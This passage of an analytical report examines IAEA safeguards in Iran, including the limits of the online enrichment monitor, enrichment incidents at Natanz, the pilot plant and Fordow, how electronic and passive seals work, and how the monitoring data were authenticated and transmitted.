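Assuming equal flow overstates the change in the reading, though, because a cascade that enriches further delivers less product. Making a kilogram of 20% uranium from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 38 separative work units, compared with 4.7 for a kilogram at 3.67%. For the same amount of work, a cascade would therefore deliver about an eighth as much, and the reading at the header would be 3.74%. If the operator fed the cascade with uranium already enriched to 3.67%, the cascade could deliver more than half the normal flow, and the reading would be close to 4.0%.

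| Flow from the 20% cascade, relative to each of the others | Header reading | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.21% | 0.54 |
| Half | 3.95% | 0.28 |
| One eighth | 3.74% | 0.07 |
| None, because the operator draws the gas off before the header | 3.67% | 0 |

Analysts could look for a small, lasting rise by averaging many readings. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't correct for a drifting pressure gauge or normal fluctuations in the plant. The operator could also offset the rise by lowering the enrichment in the other 29 cascades. If those cascades produced 3.11% and all flows were equal, the header would read 3.67%.

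An operator who wanted uranium at 20% would do better to disconnect one cascade and collect its product separately than to send it into the header, where the other gas would dilute it. Younkin and colleagues acknowledge that the OLEM can give early warning that an operator is misusing a plant to make highly enriched uranium, but would not directly detect the isolation of a single cascade to do so. In the example with 30 cascades, the remaining 29 would fill the product cylinders about 3% more slowly, so the change might show up in the cylinder weights even though it would not show up in the enrichment reading. The older CEMO monitors avoided the dilution because each one measured a single cascade, but a plant with 30 cascades would need 30 of them.

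Younkin and colleagues expected the OLEM to reduce the number of laboratory samples, and inspectors in Iran continued to take them. Samples are more precise than OLEM readings and cover different periods. A reading covers about ten minutes of flow. A sample from a product cylinder gives the average enrichment of everything the cylinder has collected, which may be months of production. An environmental sample picks up individual particles, each of which preserves the enrichment level of the gas it came from. A brief peak in enrichment can therefore be detectable in an environmental sample after it is no longer detectable in the cylinder's average, but the particle does not show when the peak occurred or how much gas was involved.

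### Pipework and undeclared places

An operator can connect cascades so that the product of one feeds the next. The final product may have the same enrichment level as before, even though the plant might now be able to reach a higher one. Inspectors look for such changes through design information verification, comparing the pipes and machines on site with the operator's declared design.

A monitor also can measure only the gas in pipes that inspectors know about. *Monte Carlo Uncertainty Quantification for an Unattended Enrichment Monitor* describes an instrument that could continuously monitor "all declared gas flow", so it would not cover a plant the state has kept secret.

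The IAEA's March 2023 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes how the agency found uranium particles in 2019 and 2020 at three locations that Iran had not declared. Public information from September 2018 indicated that Iran had stored nuclear material and equipment at one of them, Turquzabad. Satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there from November 2018, and inspectors took environmental samples in February 2019. They sampled the other two, Varamin and a site known as "Marivan", in August 2020. The agency concluded that Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing and converting uranium between 1999 and 2003, and it linked Marivan to explosive testing.

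The IAEA did not identify an enrichment plant at any of the three locations, so there was no header pipe to mount a monitor on. Inspectors needed access to the locations, which they had under the Additional Protocol until Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. In February 2023 the IAEA warned that it would be unable to rule out that Iran had made significantly more centrifuges than inspectors had observed. Enrichment readings from the declared plants could not show whether such machines existed or where they were.

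### July 2019: above 3.67% at Natanz

On 7 July 2019, Iran told the IAEA in updated design information for FEP that the plant would enrich uranium to up to 5%. The next day it told the agency that the level was "about 4.5%". The IAEA reported on 8 July that it had verified enrichment above 3.67% that day "using its on-line enrichment monitors".

The agency named no other method. Inspectors also took samples of the product on 8 July, but a report issued the same day could hardly have depended on laboratory results. The evidence that Iran had exceeded a limit of the deal therefore clearly came from the monitors.

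The IAEA confirmed only that the enrichment level was above 3.67%, and attributed the figure of 4.5% to Iran. If Iran's figure was right, the level was 0.83 percentage points over the limit, about six times the estimated error of a ten-minute reading, so the excess was easy to detect. The IAEA was also confirming something Iran had already announced. The case shows that the monitors could produce a result in hours instead of weeks, but it is weak evidence that they would have detected a change an operator was trying to hide.

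A week earlier, Iran had exceeded the other cap, on its stock of enriched uranium, which the IAEA verified on 1 July. The cap was 300 kg of UF6, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Nuclear Engineering International, citing a Reuters report based on information from diplomats, gives the stock as 205 kg of uranium on 1 July and 213.5 kg by 10 July. Iran exceeded this cap with uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, so an enrichment monitor would not have recorded anything unusual.

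### April 2021: 60% at the pilot plant

On 13 April 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would start enriching uranium to 60% at PFEP. The IAEA verified on 17 April that production had begun, and found that Iran was using a different cascade arrangement from the one inspectors had seen it preparing three days earlier. Iran declared that the product was enriched to 55.3%. Inspectors took a sample for laboratory analysis, and the agency did not mention a monitor in its report.

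The OLEM that the agency later reported removing was at FEP. Even if it worked perfectly, it could not have measured the enrichment to 60% at PFEP, another plant on the same site. Iran was feeding PFEP's cascades with gas enriched to up to 5%, the level it had declared for FEP's product, so the monitor at FEP could give normal readings while PFEP produced 60% material. The agency had also had no access to the monitor's data since February.

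Iran changed the arrangement again within days. It declared 59.6% for a sample it had taken on 20 April and said the enrichment level was fluctuating. On 22 April, inspectors took environmental samples at the plant's product sampling point. The IAEA reported the results on 11 May, more than three weeks after production began. The laboratory analysis of the gas matched the declared 55.3%, while the environmental samples showed up to 63%, which the agency considered consistent with the fluctuations Iran had described.

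A monitor on PFEP's product pipe could have shown each fluctuation as it happened, including its peak and duration. It would not have identified the new arrangement of cascades, which inspectors verified at the plant.

### January 2023: 83.7% at Fordow

On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow and found that Iran had connected two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges in a way that differed substantially from the declared design. According to the IAEA, Iran then said it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. Iran provided updated design information on 25 January, when inspectors came to verify the new arrangement.

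Iran fed the cascades with gas enriched to up to 5% and produced gas enriched to up to 60% both before and after the change. A monitor on a product pipe shared by both cascades would have shown the same enrichment level, though its pressure record might have revealed an interruption. But the change moved the 60% product from one cascade to the other, so a monitor on only one of them could have registered it.

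On 22 January, inspectors took environmental samples at the plant's product sampling point. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started producing 60% material in November 2022, or while it was replacing a feed cylinder. Six days later, inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected the product since November and found that its contents were enriched to up to 60%.

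These results are compatible because so little gas was flowing. The IAEA verified that Fordow had produced 19.2 kg of UF6 at up to 60% between 21 November and 13 February, or about 230 grams a day. A whole day's output at 83.7% would have raised the average enrichment of the 19.2 kg by only about 0.3 percentage points, and an hour's output by about 0.01. The cylinder sample was good evidence that Iran had not collected gas at 83.7% in that cylinder for long, but it could not rule out a brief peak or show whether Iran had collected any gas in another cylinder.

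The agency had no monitor at Fordow at the time. One could have helped mainly by dating the peak, since Iran had offered two possible occasions for it and the particles could not show which was right. At constant pressure, a jump from 60% to 83.7% raises the count rate from the gas by 40%. If the jump lasted for one minute of a ten-minute measurement, the average would rise to 62.4%, which might look like an ordinary fluctuation. A longer peak would be hard to miss. The calculation would be less reliable during start-up, when the pipe holds little gas and its pressure is changing.

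A monitor could also have alerted inspectors sooner. They took the samples on 22 January, and the agency reported the finding to its member states on 28 February. A delay of weeks mattered less in 2015, when Iran enriched uranium to at most 5%, than it did once Iran was enriching to 60%, which leaves only about 2% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

In March 2023, Iran supplied more data. The September edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) records that the agency assessed the information as "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and had no further questions at that stage. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), a research group in Washington, argued that the IAEA uses this double negative when it has lower confidence in a finding, and that the agency might reopen the question. A continuous record from the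 product pipe could have given inspectors a stronger basis for judging Iran's explanation, if Iran had let them see the data.

Iran International reported that the enrichment monitoring devices the agency installed that spring covered the only lines enriching to 60%. If such a device had been in place in January, inspectors would still have needed scales to determine how much gas enriched to 83.7% had passed through. They would also have had to check the pipework for a connection that let Iran draw off gas before it reached the monitor.

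## What electronic seals record and what they prove

At Natanz and Fordow, inspectors used seals to check things that an enrichment monitor cannot measure, such as whether anyone had moved a stored centrifuge or opened the monitor's casing. A seal provides evidence of access, and the IAEA stresses in its 2011 handbook of safeguards equipment that its seals give no physical protection. An operator can cut through one in seconds, but the design is meant to ensure that inspectors will find out.

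A sealing system consists of an enclosure, a wire or cable that holds it shut, and the seal that joins the ends. Inspectors have to examine all three, because an intact seal proves little if there is a hole in the enclosure. For some containers, the IAEA uses laser scanners that map the surface and show whether someone has cut the container open and welded it shut again. Each seal also needs a unique identity, so that nobody can break one and replace it with a lookalike undetected.

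### Passive seals

The IAEA's standard seal is a coin-sized copper and brass capsule that the agency has used since the 1960s. An inspector runs a wire around the item and snaps the capsule shut over the ends. According to the IAEA, to check the seal later, the inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the random scratches and solder smears inside the capsule with images taken before installation.

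Metal seals are cheap and sturdy, but checking one destroys it, and the final result is not available until the seal reaches Vienna. A seal found broken shows that someone has opened the enclosure since the last visit, but not when, how often or for how long.

Inspectors can check other passive seals on the spot. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes the COBRA seal, which has a cable of many optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable forms a unique pattern. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares it with a new photograph at each visit. The agency was using about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside metal seals. For spent fuel stored under water, it has sealing bolts that inspectors identify with ultrasound. Removing a bolt breaks a part inside it.

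### How the electronic optical seal works

An electronic seal adds a clock and a memory. The IAEA's first dates from the late 1970s. Its successor is the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), which came out of Germany's support programme for the agency, as Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment of the radiation tolerance of the EOSS seal*, explain. It works as follows:

1. An inspector passes an optical fibre around or through whatever has to stay closed and connects both ends to the seal, forming a loop.
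2. The seal sends a pulse of laser light into one end about every 125 milliseconds, or eight times a second, and checks that it arrives at the other.
3. If the light stops arriving, the seal records the date and time. When the loop closes again, it records that too, so the log also shows how long the loop was open.
4. An inspector reads the log with a dedicated reader, or the seal reports over a cable. Up to 32 seals can share one connection.

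The seal sends a pulse through its fibre loop every eighth of a second, or about 250 million times a year. The IAEA wrote in 2011 that it knew of no way to splice the fibre, whose core is 9 micrometres wide, between pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one seal could close a whole row of cabinets. Its log would then show that the loop had opened, but not at which cabinet.

The electronics sit in a case fitted with microswitches and lined with a foil of fine wires. If someone opens the case or drills into it, the seal erases the cryptographic keys it uses to check commands and encrypt its data. The seal is then unusable, which shows that someone tampered with it.

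Two lithium AA batteries in an outer housing run the seal for about two years, and IAEA staff can change them without disturbing the protected electronics. A separate emergency battery lasts about ten years and ensures that the seal can always erase its keys. Its stated purpose does not include keeping the log going, so the record may have a gap if inspectors cannot replace the main batteries in time. A seal running on batteries alone would need seven changes over the 15 years for which the deal allowed these devices. The IAEA can also connect seals to external power for long installations.

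Some newer electronic seals communicate by radio, which saves wiring. The T-1, one of these, has a plastic fibre loop that can be at least 30 metres long. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed another, the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, for the IAEA. The requirements for active seals included a battery life of at least five years.

It is easy to find figures for an EOSS's battery life, but not for how many events it can store or how often it fails. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, looked at what it would take to keep the seal reliable in German nuclear facilities for another decade. Even a low failure rate matters when an agency uses many seals. If one in a hundred of 2,000 seals failed or opened by accident each year, inspectors would have 20 incidents to explain.

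### Reading the log

Suppose an electronic seal secures a store of spare centrifuges, and the operator declares that it replaced failed machines on three days in a month. If the seal's log shows three openings of about half an hour at the declared times, it supports the declaration. A fourth opening, lasting two hours at night, would need an explanation.

Even a seal log that matches perfectly does not show how many machines left the store each time. To find out, inspectors can count the machines or use a camera. The IAEA's newer surveillance cameras accept a signal from an electronic seal, so when someone opens the seal, it records the time and can trigger the camera to photograph what they do.

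With a metal seal on the same store, an inspector would have to attend every replacement and fit a new seal afterwards. Electronic seals therefore suit places that an operator has good reason to enter often. According to the 2011 handbook, the operator's staff may attach an EOSS as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. Five years later, Fournier wrote that operators may attach or detach electronic seals, and that inspectors compare the recorded changes with the activities the operator declared.

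Electronic seals can save time and reduce radiation exposure even where nobody needs to enter the sealed space. In *Sealing Systems in German Spent Fuel Storage Facilities*, Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues (2017) expected Germany to have more than 1,000 casks of spent fuel in storage, each about six metres high, with seals on top. Replacing a seal there takes longer and exposes people to more radiation than reading one in place or remotely. Radiation was a much smaller concern in a store of centrifuges at Natanz, so the main benefit there would have been saving time.

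An unbroken log is strong evidence that nobody opened the loop. A recorded opening is only weak evidence of a violation, because a worker may have snagged the cable or the operator may have had a legitimate reason to go in. The log does give the precise time of the opening, which inspectors can then ask about.

### What the agency sealed in Iran

As well as the surplus centrifuges, Iran had to store pipework, valves, pressure transducers and the frequency inverters that control centrifuge speed, according to the European External Action Service's text of Annex I. Most of this went to Hall B of FEP. Pipework from two cascades that Iran was converting to make stable isotopes stayed at Fordow. By January 2017 the agency had confirmed that Iran had moved the surplus equipment from Fordow to Natanz.

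The annex calls for "continuous monitoring" of the stored equipment, "including through containment and surveillance measures, as necessary", but does not require a seal on each item. Based on the February 2015 inventory, Iran had to put about 11,400 centrifuges from FEP and 1,700 from Fordow into storage. This total of some 13,000, which excludes machines from the pilot plant, is far more than the number of seals the agency reported for the whole country. The agency therefore probably sealed machines in groups, closed off whole areas or relied on cameras for many of them.

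Yukiya Amano, who headed the IAEA until 2019, told a news conference that the agency had installed "some 2,000 tamper-proof seals on nuclear material and equipment", according to Iran Watch's *Iran is Implementing Nuclear-related JCPOA Commitments, Director General Amano Tells IAEA Board*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA* also gives a figure of around 2,000. These seals reveal tampering but do not prevent it, so "tamper-proof" is too strong a term. The total covers all of Iran, and no breakdown for Natanz and Fordow has been found.

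| Item | Public evidence about seals |
|---|---|
| Stored centrifuges and pipework | The deal allowed seals and cameras "as necessary" |
| Cylinders of UF6 | Amano mentioned seals on nuclear material, without naming cylinders |
| The enrichment monitor at FEP | The IAEA said that all its enclosures were under seal |
| Machines for making centrifuge parts | Inspectors found them under seal at Natanz in April 2022 |

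It is not publicly known how many of the 2,000 seals were electronic. Iran permitted electronic seals and was still doing so according to an analysis by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, that cited inspection figures for 2019. Worldwide, passive seals predominated. Fournier put the number of seals installed at nuclear facilities in 2016 at more than 23,000, and the IAEA was issuing about 16,000 metal ones a year. It verified 26,000 seals of all kinds in 2023. The worldwide mix is a poor guide to Iran, though, because the deal provided for electronic seals there.

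A seal on a cylinder of UF6 keeps an earlier measurement of its contents valid, but it cannot correct an error in the measured weight or enrichment level.

### An inference from April 2022

The clearest published example of inspectors drawing conclusions from seals in Iran involves machines that make centrifuge parts. These machines produce rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. The deal provided for seals and cameras on this equipment so that the agency could check what Iran used it for.

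On 4 April 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it had moved all the machines from its workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, to a location at Natanz. Inspectors checked the same day, and the agency reported that all the machines were still under its seals at the new location "and, therefore, were not operating".

The word "therefore" depends on four premises:

- The seals were the ones the agency had attached, and they were still on the same machines.
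- Nobody had opened a seal and closed it again without leaving evidence.
- The agency had attached the seals in such a way that no machine could run while its seal was intact.
- Inspectors had checked every machine that the statement covered.

The report gives no detail on the third premise. The conclusion would be justified if the seal blocked a moving part or a power connection, or was on a closed crate, but not if it merely identified the machine. The report also omits the type of seal, which affects the second premise. If the seals were electronic, inspectors could have read the logs on the spot. If they were metal, inspectors could see on 4 April that the wires and capsules looked intact, but the full examination had to wait until the seals were back in Vienna, and the agency did not remove them until 12 April.

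If all four premises hold, these machines were idle from the time the agency sealed them until the visit, including during the move. The seals provide no evidence of whether Iran was making rotor tubes on other equipment.

The seals stayed on for eight more days. On 9 April, Iran asked the agency to install cameras at the new location. The agency did so on 12 April and then removed the seals, so the machines were always covered by either seals or cameras. Also on 12 April, Iran said it would use the machines to produce rotor tubes and bellows, and on 13 April it said the machines would start that day.

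A seal that prevents a machine from being used has to come off before the machine can run, and inspectors then need to know how many parts it is making. Cameras can help with that, but the agency understood that the recordings would stay in storage until Iran resumed its commitments under the deal. Until then, inspectors could not watch the recordings, although they had been able to examine the seals during visits.

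### Protecting the enrichment monitor

The agency also had to be able to show that nobody had tampered with the OLEM, its enrichment monitor at FEP. A reading is weak evidence if someone could have opened the instrument, altered it and closed it again.

According to the IAEA, the system's components sit in sealed boxes connected by special tubing, and a special paint reveals attempts to tamper with the system. The computer that calculates the results and encrypts the data is in a tamper-indicating cabinet. The cabinet and all other enclosures are under IAEA seal. The system has spare components and can run on batteries, so a power cut alone does not interrupt the record.

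The seal, paint and tubing each cover a weak point that the others leave. The seal protects only the box's opening, but damage to the paint can reveal an attempt to get in through the walls. The tubing encloses the connections between boxes, where someone could otherwise reach the signals without opening a box.

Inspectors have to check paint and metal seals in person, and they cannot tell from a damaged seal when the damage occurred. If they find a damaged box 30 days after their last visit, they have to question all 30 days of readings. But if an electronic seal recorded an opening on day 28, and nothing else is damaged, they can still rely on the readings from the first 27 days.

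If the monitor's sealed box is intact, that shows nobody has interfered with the sensors, but they may have been miscalibrated from the start. The seals would also remain intact if an operator drew gas off before it reached the monitor.

### Weaknesses and replacement

Independent testers have found weaknesses in seals, and Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* mentions that certain optical types are known to be vulnerable to tampering. The IAEA tests seals before relying on them, combines them with other devices and replaces older designs.

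An independent body assesses every type of seal for vulnerabilities before the agency authorises it. Sandia assessed the EOSS in the late 1990s. According to Richter and colleagues, new safeguards equipment must also pass tests of resistance to heat, humidity, vibration, shock, dropping, electromagnetic interference, neutrons and gamma rays. A usability review and extensive field trials complete the process.

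Where inspectors cannot easily measure the material again, the agency often covers a possible route for removing it with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. If each had a 5% chance of missing an intrusion, and they failed independently, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.25%. But if a single fault could disable both devices, that chance could be almost as high as with one device alone.

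The IAEA replaced its first electronic seal with the EOSS partly because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the older model. The metal seal has lasted much longer. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), a paper by IAEA staff, notes that the metal seal had been in service in various forms for more than 50 years. The IAEA has developed a more secure passive seal, which it planned to use more widely from 2023. Inspectors can check the new seal on the spot with a reader instead of waiting for a result from Vienna, but it has no clock, so only an electronic seal can show when someone opened an enclosure.

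## How the data were authenticated and where they went

Seals, paint and tubing protected the hardware of the enrichment monitor at Natanz, but its readings passed through Iranian-controlled buildings before reaching an inspector. The IAEA treats its data routes as insecure and uses cryptography to protect all data sent over them, according to its 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*.

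### Four properties of a usable reading

Inspectors can use a reading from the monitor, such as an enrichment level of 3.67% at 2 p.m., only if it has four properties.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The reading came from the IAEA's own monitor | Someone connects a computer that imitates the monitor |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the reading since | The monitor records 5%, and someone alters it to 3.67% |
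| Confidentiality | Only people entitled to the reading can see it | A hostile state taps the cable and learns how the plant is running |
| Availability | Inspectors can get the reading when they need it | The host locks the room where the computer stands |

Authentication lets inspectors verify that a record is genuine and unaltered, and encryption keeps its contents confidential. Neither ensures that inspectors receive the record, because a host that can't forge or read it can still withhold it.

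Any of the agency's devices can hold authentic data that inspectors can't retrieve. A monitor's flawless encrypted record may sit in a cabinet that the host won't let inspectors approach, or inspectors may be unable to connect to a seal that has logged every opening correctly. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that cameras at Iran's Karaj workshop kept recording for the agency after February 2021, although inspectors had lost access to the site.

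### From the pipe to the working space

At Natanz, the signal for each reading came from a detector unit on a header pipe. The agency's first installation had several of these units, according to Lebrun and colleagues. The signal went through the protective tubing to the computer in the sealed cabinet. The computer calculated the enrichment level, stored it and sent it on in encrypted form. Inspectors could check the level on site, according to the IAEA.

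The NNSA instead describes a small computer inside the OLEM that analyses the data and sends the results over an encrypted network to a remote computer, where an inspector retrieves them. The NNSA was describing the instrument in general, and the IAEA was describing the system at Natanz, so they may have been referring to different versions. It's also possible that both computers did part of the calculation.

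It matters which computer authenticated the data first, because the data were vulnerable to tampering until then. If it was the computer in the detector unit, someone who cut into the tubing could have stopped the readings but not changed them undetected. If it was the cabinet computer, only the tubing and the seals protected the data between the detector unit and the cabinet. Neither account establishes which computer it was.

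Younkin and colleagues had designed a redundant network for the detector units, with a built-in gateway that would have let electronic seals report over the same network as the enrichment readings. The IAEA's account of Natanz mentions redundant components but no gateway.

| Stage | Protection | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Detector unit on the pipe | Sealed box and special paint | The IAEA's description of Natanz |
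| Connections between boxes | Special tubing | The IAEA's description of Natanz |
| Computer that calculates and stores | Sealed, tamper-indicating cabinet; battery power | The IAEA's description of Natanz |
| Link out of the cabinet | Encryption | The IAEA's description, which names no destination |
| Computer in the IAEA's working space | Not described | The deal, which provided for sending recordings there |
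| Headquarters in Vienna | Not described | Disputed |

### How a signature protects a reading

A digital signature lets someone in Vienna check a reading without trusting anyone who handled it on the way. It depends on two matching numbers, called keys. The private key stays inside the sensor's protected housing. The public key can be given to anyone, including the host. The procedure is as follows:

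1. The sensor's computer condenses the reading, together with its time and a serial number, into a short number called a hash. Changing a single digit of the reading produces a different hash.
2. The computer combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature.
3. The reading and its signature travel together.
4. The recipient uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash, and compares this with a hash calculated afresh from the reading. If the two match, the reading is genuine.

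In a simple example of RSA, a common signature method, the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of a reading is 5. The sensor calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The recipient calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash.

If someone replaces the reading in transit with one whose hash is 8, the signature still gives 5, so the recipient rejects the reading. A forger would need the private key to sign the replacement. Anyone could work out the key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody has a practical way of factoring.

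The IAEA can therefore authenticate a signed reading whether it leaves Natanz over an Iranian telephone line, by satellite or on a memory card carried by an inspector. Iran can withhold the reading but can't change it undetected.

The time and the serial number guard against replayed and deleted readings. An operator could record a week of genuine readings at 3.67% and play them back while the plant enriched to 5%. Each signature would still be valid, but the times would be a week old. If the operator deleted readings, the serial numbers would have a gap, though the gap would not show why the readings were missing.

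Some systems use a single secret key at both ends. This is simpler and protects against outsiders just as well, but anyone who can check a reading can also forge one. The IAEA therefore couldn't give Iran the key, and without it Iran couldn't check a reading it suspected the agency of inventing. With a pair of keys, Iran could check every reading without being able to forge any. The IAEA couldn't forge one either, provided it had kept no copy of the private key.

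The published descriptions of the OLEM mention encryption but not the method of authentication. Lebrun and colleagues wrote that the field version used the agency's standard approaches to data security, and the 2011 handbook calls for cryptographic authentication of data from unattended systems. The monitor therefore very likely authenticated its data, but it is unclear whether it used a key pair or a shared key.

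Authentication also depends on how well the housing protects the key. In the agency's newer surveillance cameras, a protected core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets, and actively detects tampering. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2016), three layers of cryptography protect the images. Protection in these cameras starts at the sensor, whereas the OLEM relied partly on a pressure signal shared with the operator. A false value that entered the system before authentication would have appeared genuine.

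### State-of-health messages and batteries

A monitor that has stopped sending data may have broken down, lost power or been attacked. To narrow down the cause, the agency's equipment provides data on its own condition as well as on the plant. These "state of health" data show, for example, whether a device is still working.

Since 2007 the IAEA has run a data centre at its Vienna headquarters for equipment connected from around the world. Its computers collect state-of-health data every night, and screens show technicians where a problem may be developing. The technicians can sometimes predict a failure and correct it remotely. The agency expects a system monitored this way to be, in principle, significantly more reliable than one serviced at fixed intervals.

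Nightly reports help most where visits are rare. If a detector fails three days after a visit and the next visit is on day 30, inspectors lose 27 days of readings before they discover the fault. With nightly reports, they would know within a day, although they might still have to travel to the plant to repair the detector. At Natanz, where inspectors could have daily access, a report to a computer in their working space would have given them most of the same benefit.

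The OLEM has a battery backup that keeps it recording when the mains power fails. A power cut alone would therefore not explain a missing record, and inspectors would have reason to look for another cause. Without the batteries, the monitor would stop during a power cut, and nobody could tell afterwards what the plant was producing in the meantime.

The IAEA's description doesn't give the battery life. Another IAEA instrument, a neutron detector that travels on casks of spent fuel, can measure and store data for up to eight weeks on battery power, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

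### What paragraph 67.1 provides for

The deal is the best evidence of where Iran agreed the data could go. In the European External Action Service's text, the electronic seals "communicate their status within nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors", and the recordings go "to IAEA working space in individual nuclear sites". The text does not name Vienna as a destination or prohibit sending the data there.

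The wording suggests that the negotiators meant the automatic link to end at the site. They limited both the seals and the measuring devices this way, and Iran and the IAEA had long disagreed about remote monitoring, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

The provision on sending recordings deals directly with where they go, and it names the working space as the destination. The paragraph's clause on other approved technologies is more general. The IAEA could have claimed that this clause covered transmission to headquarters, which had been part of its practice since 1997, but it is hard to see why the negotiators would have named the working space if the general clause already allowed a link to Vienna.

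The paragraph therefore gave the IAEA no clear right to a live link, but it didn't prevent Iran from agreeing to one or inspectors from passing on what they had read. The agency had to report to its Board of Governors and the UN Security Council, so the results had to leave the site in some form. It is unclear whether the monitor sent them directly to Vienna.

*Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that the equipment could send measurements to inspectors at the site but could not "beam the data directly back to IAEA headquarters in Vienna". The chapter describes the arrangements in the future tense, so it is good evidence of how informed readers understood the deal at the outset, but not of what the agency later did at Natanz.

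The IAEA's report of February 2016 is no more specific. The agency wrote that Iran was permitting seals that communicated "within nuclear sites" and was facilitating the automated collection of recordings. It left out the words about the working space, but it cited paragraph 67.1, so the omission was probably an abbreviation.

### Did the readings go to Vienna live?

In a June 2016 article on the agency's work in Iran, the IAEA Bulletin reported that remote surveillance systems were sending the agency 25% more images and nuclear data each day than before the deal took effect, and almost twice as many as before 2014. This seems at first to contradict the Belfer guide.

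The article's wording weakens the contradiction. It describes the data as going "to the IAEA", which could mean to a computer in the agency's room at Natanz. The agency uses similar language in the same issue about a Japanese reprocessing plant, whose monitoring data it describes as going in real time to an IAEA inspection centre at the plant.

The figures also seem to count mostly camera images. A chart beside the article shows increases of more than 52% and more than 90% "in images a day". A 52% rise under the interim agreement followed by another 25% under the deal would be a total increase of 90% (1.52 × 1.25 = 1.90), so these are almost certainly the same figures as in the text, and in the chart they refer only to images.

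Finally, the comparison begins before 2014. Some systems in Iran were evidently transmitting images before paragraph 67.1 existed, so the article can't show what the paragraph allowed. The article also doesn't name the enrichment monitor.

Another article in the same issue describes the monitor as able to "store or transmit to IAEA headquarters the enrichment level in real time". This describes the instrument's capabilities, and may not describe its use at Natanz, because the agency was planning to install it in other countries too. When the IAEA introduced the Natanz installation in January 2016, it mentioned inspectors checking the level on site but did not mention sending data to Vienna.

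The agency's same-day report in July 2019 that Iran had exceeded 3.67% enrichment doesn't prove there was a live link, because an inspector at Natanz could also have read the result and sent it on that day.

The clearest later statement, about cameras, came from Rafael Grossi, the agency's head since 2019, who showed journalists a sample camera in December 2021. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera*, he said that it was "not connected" to a general network or computer, and pointed out where it stored its data. Such a camera could not have been sending live images to Vienna over the internet, although his words do not rule out a closed network within a site.

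By then, however, Iran had stopped giving the agency the recordings. The transparency measures Iran ended that February included the "use of modern technologies", according to an IAEA report (2021). The camera arrangements at the end of that year may have differed from those of 2016, and Grossi was not talking about the enrichment monitor.

The most likely account is that the monitor sent its readings automatically to the agency's working space at Natanz, and that inspectors passed them on from there. This fits the wording of the deal, the Belfer guide and the agency's description of the installation, and nothing in the June 2016 article rules it out. None of these sources gives the practical details. It remains unclear:

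- whether inspectors carried the data out on storage media or sent them over a connection of their own;
- how often they did so;
- whether Vienna received the full gamma-ray spectra or only the calculated enrichment levels;
- whether Iran ever agreed to a direct link that the deal did not require.

The third point affects how much the experts in Vienna could check. They needed the full spectra to repeat the correction for deposits on the pipe wall, and would have had to accept the monitor's own calculation if they received only a percentage.

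The amount of data was small enough for even a slow telephone line to carry. A detector unit that completes a spectrum every ten minutes produces 144 a day. If each spectrum has 1,024 channels and each channel takes four bytes, that comes to about 0.6 megabytes a day. Pressure and temperature readings every ten seconds add less than 0.1 megabytes.

### Remote transmission in other states

The IAEA uses the term "remote monitoring" for sending data from a site to its headquarters or a regional office. The agency had 6 systems connected this way in 1999 and 233 in 2010, of which 140 were surveillance systems and 93 were radiation monitors. The data travelled by telephone line, broadband or satellite, usually through an encrypted virtual private network. The IAEA said the monthly communication cost was typically about the same as for a home internet connection.

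Many devices still had no link to IAEA headquarters. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Surveillance Laboratory* (2015), inspectors collect some cameras' recordings at the facility, while other cameras transmit theirs to Vienna. IranWire gives an undated figure of more than 400 connected cameras out of 1,250, or about a third. If that is roughly right, most cameras were unconnected, and Iran was not unusual in having some.

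The agency doesn't always want a remote monitoring link. Every proposal for one has to pass a cost–benefit analysis, and according to the 2011 handbook, remote monitoring may not be worthwhile at some ordinary power reactors where inspectors already have the wider access that an Additional Protocol gives them.

| Site | Data | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium store at Sellafield, United Kingdom | Status of electronic seals, checked weekly | Luxembourg, then the IAEA |
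| Mochovce nuclear power plant, Slovakia (trial) | Camera images and seal data, daily | Vienna |
| Rokkasho reprocessing plant, Japan | Monitoring data from more than 20 systems, in real time | IAEA centre at the plant |
| FEP at Natanz, Iran | Enrichment readings and seal status | IAEA working space on the site, under the deal |

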